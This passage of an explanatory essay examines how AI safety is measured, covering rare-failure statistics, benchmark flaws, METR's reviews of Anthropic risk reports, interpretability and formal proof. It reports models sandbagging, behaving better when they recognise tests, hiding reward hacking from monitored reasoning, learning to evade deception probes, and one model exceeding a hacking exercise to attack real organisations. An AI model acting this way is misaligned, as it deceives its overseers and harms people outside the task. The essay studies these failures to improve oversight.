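P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

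where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one point higher, it is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 95% for an item with a discrimination of 3. Here "ability" can mean a disposition such as refusing harmful requests.

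Safety looks like several qualities rather than one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained 77% of the variation between the 134 models with complete scores, while a single factor explained 47%. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. An average of these three benchmarks would count refusal twice, so a developer could raise it by making a model refuse more of everything. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with how strictly models refused.

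The third factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm, is less convincing. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks whose scorers search answers for set phrases. AdvBench's prompts are openly harmful, much like HarmBench's, so the factor may partly reflect how the two benchmarks score answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the factors are not necessarily validated constructs, and that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

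Researchers have found that about ten well-chosen items could reproduce the scores of several benchmarks at 1–3% of the usual cost. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports similar savings on some of its six benchmarks. A shorter test is easier to run often, but it has any faults of the long one.

The wider field has the same weaknesses. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and two test for risks that nobody has anticipated. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those justify the severity levels they assign. More than two thirds of the 210 test a single exchange, although people often have long conversations with chatbots.

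Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often real users raise the subject. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a large collection of real conversations:

| Subject | Requests refused | Share of real use | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
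| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The paper prints about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but its formula gives the figures used here. The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, yet the estimated number of failures is six times as high for sexual content because users bring it up much more often. The calculation leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than a thousand about sexual content.

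### No failures in 3,000 trials

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate would be unacceptable, and a test may well find none. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out at the usual 95% level, set this equal to 5%:

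(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 against concluding that there is no risk just because no bad events have been observed.

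| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a billion uses is not many for a popular chatbot, and few developers have the resources to check three billion test answers. The problem is older than language models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small chance of failure.

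By the same arithmetic, common harms are easier to test for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is more than enough. But if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a model would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that developers should publish the upper limit on the failure rate instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful answers.

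The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the prompts in AI tests often aren't independent. Benchmark makers commonly write many prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With 25 prompts per template and a *ρ* of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

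Failures also come in clusters, unlike the cancers in the Swedish trial, where one woman's cancer didn't make the next woman's more likely. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each and reported harmful responses to four prompts. For one of those, about half the answers were bad. The report didn't give the number of bad answers out of all 1,640, which is closer to what users would experience. Failures can also cluster after release, when a person finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards and posts it online for thousands of others to copy. The failure rate can then jump overnight although the model hasn't changed.

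The other assumption is that the test cases are representative of real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real users. By one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.06 against the real queries. The difference is partly intended, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can say how accurate the imitation is. If a model fails mainly on a kind of request that the test leaves out, finding no failures in the test puts no upper limit on how often the model fails in real use.

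One way to learn more from a small test is to extrapolate from its most dangerous prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a team led by Erik Jones of Anthropic estimated the probability *p* that each prompt would produce a harmful answer. This probability is often above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. The team converted each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and looked at the ten highest. Near the top, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. By extending the line, the team could predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer.

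In a test that used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for such a small sample, but a factor of ten is a wide margin if the harm is a chemical weapon. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so it helps when there are too few test prompts but not when they are unrepresentative of real use.

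Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Suppose a hypothetical team can defeat 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a model would have to pass about 4,400 fixed benchmark prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. A real team would have to measure its success rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur finds that companies almost never report such rates.

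Even good success rates would be misleading if a model recognised tests and behaved better in them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that the tests come from the same ecosystem as the models and so are not an external check on them.

### Whose idea of harm?

Better statistics can't settle what to count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, and notes that the estimate depends on how the tester defines "failure". Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as an explanation of how criminals use data breaches to obtain private information. One scorer penalises any substantial explanation, while another penalises only usable instructions.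 A critic of claim B can fairly say that this is a disagreement about values, which no instrument will resolve. Yu and colleagues add that different demographic groups sometimes rate the harm of the same scenario differently, so an average score may reflect one group's view without showing it.

The same is true in medicine, and doctors measure things anyway. The 20% limit in the mammography trial was a value judgement that the advantages of AI were worth, at most, about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The researchers fixed the limit in advance and published the full range of uncertainty, so anyone who thinks it too generous can apply a stricter one. AI-supported screening would have failed a 10% limit, because the data were compatible with an 18% increase in interval cancers.

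Kaur shows how to do this for AI. A regulator first decides how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. Suppose the regulator initially considers failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator should ask for about 4,600 trials without a failure. If it is a hundred times as bad, the number is about 9,200. Test results can't determine how much worse a wrongful release is, but two people who disagree about that can still accept the same results.

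This reply works well when people agree about what to count but disagree about how much it matters. It is weaker for categories such as privacy or hate, where the benchmarks seem to count different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend scoring separate properties separately and giving a reason for the weights in any combined score. Testers could likewise report separate results for rival definitions of harm. A law that forbids "unsafe" models would still need a single definition. With the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the choice of definition could determine whether 97% or only 12% of a set of answers break the law.

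## Why safety tests can mislead

A tumour grows in the same way whether or not anyone is looking for it. The researchers in the Swedish mammography trial could take this for granted, but people who test language models can't, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This is one of six problems with assessing AI that the United Nations panel lists in its July 2026 report:

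- Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they largely design the safety tests themselves.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a published test.
- A growing number of tests are too easy.
- Models can deceive the people who test them.
- Models may recognise tests.
- Existing methods don't suit AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks without direct supervision.

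Harder questions can fix a test that is too easy, and secret questions can fix one that a model has memorised. The other problems are harder to fix, and some get worse as models improve.

### Tests that are too easy or have leaked

The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% by spring 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, its scores can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

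This becomes a safety problem when a developer uses low scores to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. For example, by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. People who work with a model every day may judge it well, but such a small internal survey is much closer to a developer's impression than to a test that outsiders can repeat.

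Models memorise test questions because benchmarks are often on the internet, where developers collect their training text. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology exam looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse the 520 prompts in AdvBench looks safer than it is. Testers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but then other researchers can't check whether the questions were any good.

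### Graders who know less than the model

Anyone with an answer key can mark a multiple-choice test, but marking a long security analysis may take more expertise than the grader has. A grader who can't check the substance has to judge the analysis by how it reads. The UN panel notes that language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and that users often take confident wording as a sign of reliability, a mistake graders can also make.

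Testers often use another AI model to help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built an automated monitor to find cases where models had cheated in its evaluations. AISI refined the monitor several times and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified. It still describes its counts as lower bounds. That caution is right because the monitor may miss more than estimated, since people can only identify cheating they are able to spot.

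A model could also deceive its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they did it spontaneously. This is only mildly reassuring, since successful sandbagging looks the same as a lack of skill.

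The UN panel says that government testers mostly receive the data that developers choose to share, so they may have less information than both the company and the model.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is now common and may change how the model behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

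A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for an effect on actions in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

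Even the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema complains that Anthropic's published results give little or no estimate of this effect. Developers could measure it by giving a model two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing its behaviour. Ideally, the model would behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Test results would then be valid even if the model recognised every test.

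An example OpenAI published shows why a good test result can be ambiguous. A model had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. In its written reasoning, it first raised the possibility of using code anyway because nobody might know. It then noted that the people in charge would see the code run, and concluded that it had better obey. A test would correctly record this as obedience, but we couldn't infer from that result what the model would do if its actions were less visible.

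Tests also provide much weaker evidence about rare failures if models adapt to being tested. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of those trials and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they rule out only failure rates above 1 in 40. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take 75,000 trials. This is a worst case, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is like this. But without measuring how suspicion affects its behaviour, nobody can say how far it is from the worst case.

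Models can also mistake real people for part of a simulation. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

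Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

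Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations that investigated the incident disagree over whether better training or greater awareness of being in an evaluation explains the improvement. The newer models should also be safer in ordinary use if training explains it, but they may not be if awareness does.

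### Measures that become training targets

Developers train models to score well on the things they measure. When a measure is only an indirect sign of what they want, training can raise the score without producing what they want. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this makes companies' alignment benchmark results hard to interpret, because it is difficult to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

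Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

In fact, the model had become less likely to mention its shortcuts. It left 11.2% of them unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts also became 26% more common during the run, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If these features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. The mentioned ones fell only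 from about 89 to 80, so most of the drop in shortcut-related language must have come from the model saying less about each one.

In a similar Google run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any model Google released. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

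A model's written reasoning may become misleading even if developers don't deliberately penalise what it says. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to use openly available models to reproduce earlier experiments on cheating. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Although nobody had set out to punish the models for mentioning their cheating, the models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have favoured honest-sounding solutions because they were closer to what the models wrote before the training.

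### Tests that differ from real use

A test result applies to a particular version of a model in particular conditions, and users may encounter a different version or different conditions. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A developer who tests mainly in English will therefore underestimate the danger in much of the world. The panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might involve mobile money platforms in local languages and so look nothing like the scams in a benchmark.

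Agents make testing harder because their actions change the situation they are working in. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, an agent's mistake can affect the rest of its task. If it deletes the wrong file on its third step, it has to finish without that file. When several agents interact, they can also fail to coordinate, or collude, in ways that a test of one agent can't reveal.

A safety test can make a model look more dangerous than the version released to the public. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. This is the right way to find out what the model can do, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from it.

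High benchmark scores don't settle arguments about a model's usefulness either. Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that a day after Google announced the model's impressive benchmark results, some people doubted its performance in real work. Complaints that early are weak evidence, but Google couldn't refute them by citing the benchmarks, because the complaint was that the benchmarks had missed something.

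### METR's review of a low-risk verdict

All these problems bear on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (summer 2026), which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. The argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for checking on them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that many of the later claims treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none. This is reasonable if the first claim is true, but if it is false, Anthropic might see nothing wrong even in a badly misaligned model. The report's own list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

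Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

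The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing, and a reviewer who wanted to please the company is unlikely to have written this.

Agreeing with a conclusion is consistent with rejecting much of the argument for it. A model can be safe because it isn't able to cause a catastrophe or because it has no tendency to. METR found the evidence of inability fairly convincing and the evidence about tendencies poor.

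However, evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous goes out of date. In October 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4 and also agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. Even then, METR thought the model could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss. Each more capable model needs a new argument that it is still too weak, and the tests that could support that argument are getting too easy.

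This argument already shows signs of weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but remained uncertain because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so other scientists can't evaluate it themselves. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that more concrete public evidence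 should come before any talk of auditing.

### What passing a test is worth

The safety of a system that may react to being tested can still be partly measured, because many harms, such as a missed cancer or a car crash, leave traces outside the test. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report that draws on 25 expert interviews, AISI concluded that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems, but warned that they rely on properties of those systems that may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December many of those properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

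A better response is to give a pass less weight. Suppose a test catches a fraction *d* of the unsafe models that don't recognise it, and a fraction *w* of unsafe models recognise it and behave well. If safe models always pass, then a pass divides the odds that a model is unsafe by

1 / [1 − *d*(1 − *w*)].

A safety test might catch 90% of the unsafe models that don't recognise it as a test, and none of those that do. If no unsafe models recognise it, a pass cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of ten. If half recognise it, the factor is only 1.8. If 90% do, it is 1.1, and the test is hardly worth running. Making the test stricter doesn't help much, because when half of the unsafe models recognise it, catching all the others would still cut the odds by a factor of only two.

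Failing a safety test is much stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that is trying to look safe has no reason to fail. But a failure isn't conclusive. The experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. A model that breaks the rules in an obviously artificial story might follow them in real life. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to dismiss failures on those grounds, since the model assumed the situation was artificial when the people in it were real.

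### Better tests and their limits

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. The UN panel describes a move towards tests in which a model carries out a task in a working software environment instead of answering fixed questions. These tests cost more to build, and few organisations have invested enough in them. Small inconsistencies can also reveal that a task is a test, so AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises making the data and tool responses realistic too.

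Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI's hacking exercise included real internet access, and real people suffered the consequences. The institute's cyber tests no longer include such access as standard. The exercise also suggests that realism may not be enough, because a model that dismisses real people as simulated could treat any test the same way, however lifelike.

Testers can also examine a model's internal activity. They can train a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to predict from this activity whether the model is being honest. Anthropic's 43% figure shows that such methods can reveal test awareness that a model never puts into words. But outside testers can use these methods on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual.

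Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, as long as the model reasons in writing. AISI estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that earlier models could solve problems that take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take about 40 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at evading some kinds of monitoring when told to.

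The third remedy is to keep measuring after release, when the users and tasks are real. The UN panel suggests analysing patterns of use, collecting reports from users and maintaining public databases of incidents. But there is no common standard for analysing people's conversations without invading their privacy, and the makers of open-weight models can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

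Even a company with complete records may struggle to find serious incidents in them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious, but that finding depended on one Claude model recognising another's misconduct.

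The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. That delay may be tolerable for a maths tutor that gives away too many answers, because the company can correct it and most students will recover. For the most serious harms, monitoring has to catch the problem before the damage is done, and there has to be evidence that a model is safe before anyone releases it.

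## Research agendas: testing, understanding, proof and safer design

An engineer can trust a bridge because heavy lorries have crossed it for years, because she has inspected the steel or checked the calculations, or because she chose a design in which no single broken part can bring down the rest. Testing a finished AI model is like watching the lorries cross, except that the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

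Researchers who think that tests of finished models are still informative study and correct those models. Those who doubt it try to understand a model's internal workings, prove limits on what it can do, or build a different kind of system. Many people work on more than one of these agendas, but each agenda rests on a different assumption about where trustworthy evidence will come from.

### Testing and correction

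The testing agenda assumes that today's models fail in ways that resemble the failures of future ones. Its method is a loop:

1. Testers attack a model, or watch it work, until it fails.
2. Developers look for the cause, then change the training or add a safeguard such as a filter.
3. Testers try again with cases the developers haven't seen.
4. The company releases the model in stages and returns to the first step when something goes wrong.

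The loop has worked best against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a July meeting, that its testers now rarely get past all the defences of the leading closed models. But they often find that only one layer of safeguards holds, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave therefore wants developers to test each part separately and use the results to argue that the whole system is safe.

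Researchers can also improve the tests themselves. When models know more than their graders, the graders can check their answers against experimental results. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, gives a model the set-up of a real but unpublished experiment and grades its prediction against the result. Noam Brown of OpenAI said at the same meeting that GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a hacking test and its predecessor 79%, but that the scores were this close only because the older model had thought for longer. Brown recommends testing models at several thinking times and extrapolating, since a model that looks harmless when it thinks briefly may be dangerous when someone pays for more thinking.

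Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can practise only on AI that is too weak to overpower humanity. They say the first system strong enough to do so will have options that no earlier system had, and if safety methods fail on that system, nobody will get to correct them. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

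The usual reply is that developers will probably build future models in similar ways, so present models should show bad tendencies while these are still survivable. Berger and Oehlsen add that progress in capabilities has made it possible to study safety questions by experiment. The hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real organisations supports this reply, because investigators could reproduce the failure and newer models behaved better.

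Yet the newer models may only have become better at recognising tests, which would matter most in the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The value of testing also depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities arrive. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, a method that is starting to fail should produce small failures first. If several dangerous abilities arrive together, or models hide the small failures, there may be no warning. So testing present models is a good way to discover problems, but finding none is weak evidence that a much stronger system would be safe.

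### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. They assume that its internal activity reveals what it is doing, and that this is harder to fake than the answers. They proceed roughly as follows:

1. Divide the model's activity into units.
2. Describe what makes each unit active and what it contributes to the output.
3. Switch the unit off, or strengthen it, and check that the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.
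4. Trace how the units combine to perform a task.

The first step was difficult for years because many neurons, the obvious units to study, seemed to have several unrelated functions. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons to save space. They began to train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a longer list of simpler features, and studied those features instead.

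Several findings in 2026 suggest this detour may have been unnecessary. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a computation can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that much of the field, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence.

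Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

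On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that grow to cover related ideas during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity the researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme of what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron whose output is easy to describe can still be active in otherwise unrelated contexts. One neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer.

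Even if most neurons are readable, a large model may have too many active at once for anyone to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that a model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the researchers kept just the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the model chosen for that token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has so many more.

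### From readable neurons to a safety claim

These findings can support a claim that a model is safe only if they cover the computations that could cause harm. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles are unexplained, that is between 65,000 and 130,000, and nobody knows whether a dangerous tendency would need more than a few of them. A small average error can also hide a large error on rare tasks.

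The descriptions would also have to be causal. Atticus Geiger of Goodfire told the Seoul meeting that labelling a direction in a model's activity "deception" is no evidence that the direction contributes to deception. Researchers have to change the activity and see whether the deception stops. They also need to know what happens outside their sample. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet, which is much harder than explaining how an existing model behaves on familiar text.

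A fair test of reading neurons would be to hide bad behaviours in some models but not others, then see whether auditors who don't know which models were changed can find the behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took a step towards this and found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

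Training may also teach models to defeat such tools. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI trained models with a penalty whenever a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, detected deception. A stronger penalty mostly taught the models to hide their deception, either by justifying the cheating or by changing the activity that the probe read. At some settings the penalty produced honest work, so developers might be able to use probes in training if they don't then rely on the same probes as evidence of honesty.

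The leading laboratories have scaled back their ambition to explain models fully. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering models to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) attributes it partly to models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. The team also has real misbehaviour to investigate, and understanding those cases often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. This work can be useful without an explanation of every neuron, but the unexplained neurons still matter for any claim that a model contains nothing dangerous.

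### Proof and its model of the world

A proof can cover every case, including those that no tester would think of. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to use this advantage for AI. Their scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

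Suppose an AI controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change the patient's blood sugar. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls dangerously low. The verifier must prove that no sequence of doses the AI might choose would break this rule, for any meal or exercise the equations allow.

The central assumption is that people can write down a world model and a specification that are good enough. If a fever changes the patient's response to insulin and the equations leave fevers out, the proof remains valid and the patient may still collapse. Let *ε* be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the world model is right, and *δ* the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

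probability of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

A proof that cuts *ε* to one in a billion achieves little if *δ* is 1%. Reducing *δ* requires comparing the world model's equations with real patients, not more proof. Allowing for a wide enough range of responses to insulin would make the model more likely to include the true one, but might also make it impossible to prove that any useful dose is safe.

Proof has been most successful in software, where the world model is simplest because a programming language has exact rules. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Even that proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

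Such proofs used to take experts years, and AI is now reducing the work involved. Berger and Oehlsen mention Theorem, a start-up that uses AI to scale up code verification. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme based on the wider scheme.

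These efforts have strengthened the verifier much more than the world model. Nobody has produced a credible mathematical description of everything a general-purpose assistant might affect, including the people who read its answers. A more realistic goal is to prove that an AI can't get out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. Such a proof would be valuable even if nobody understood the AI.

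### Safer design

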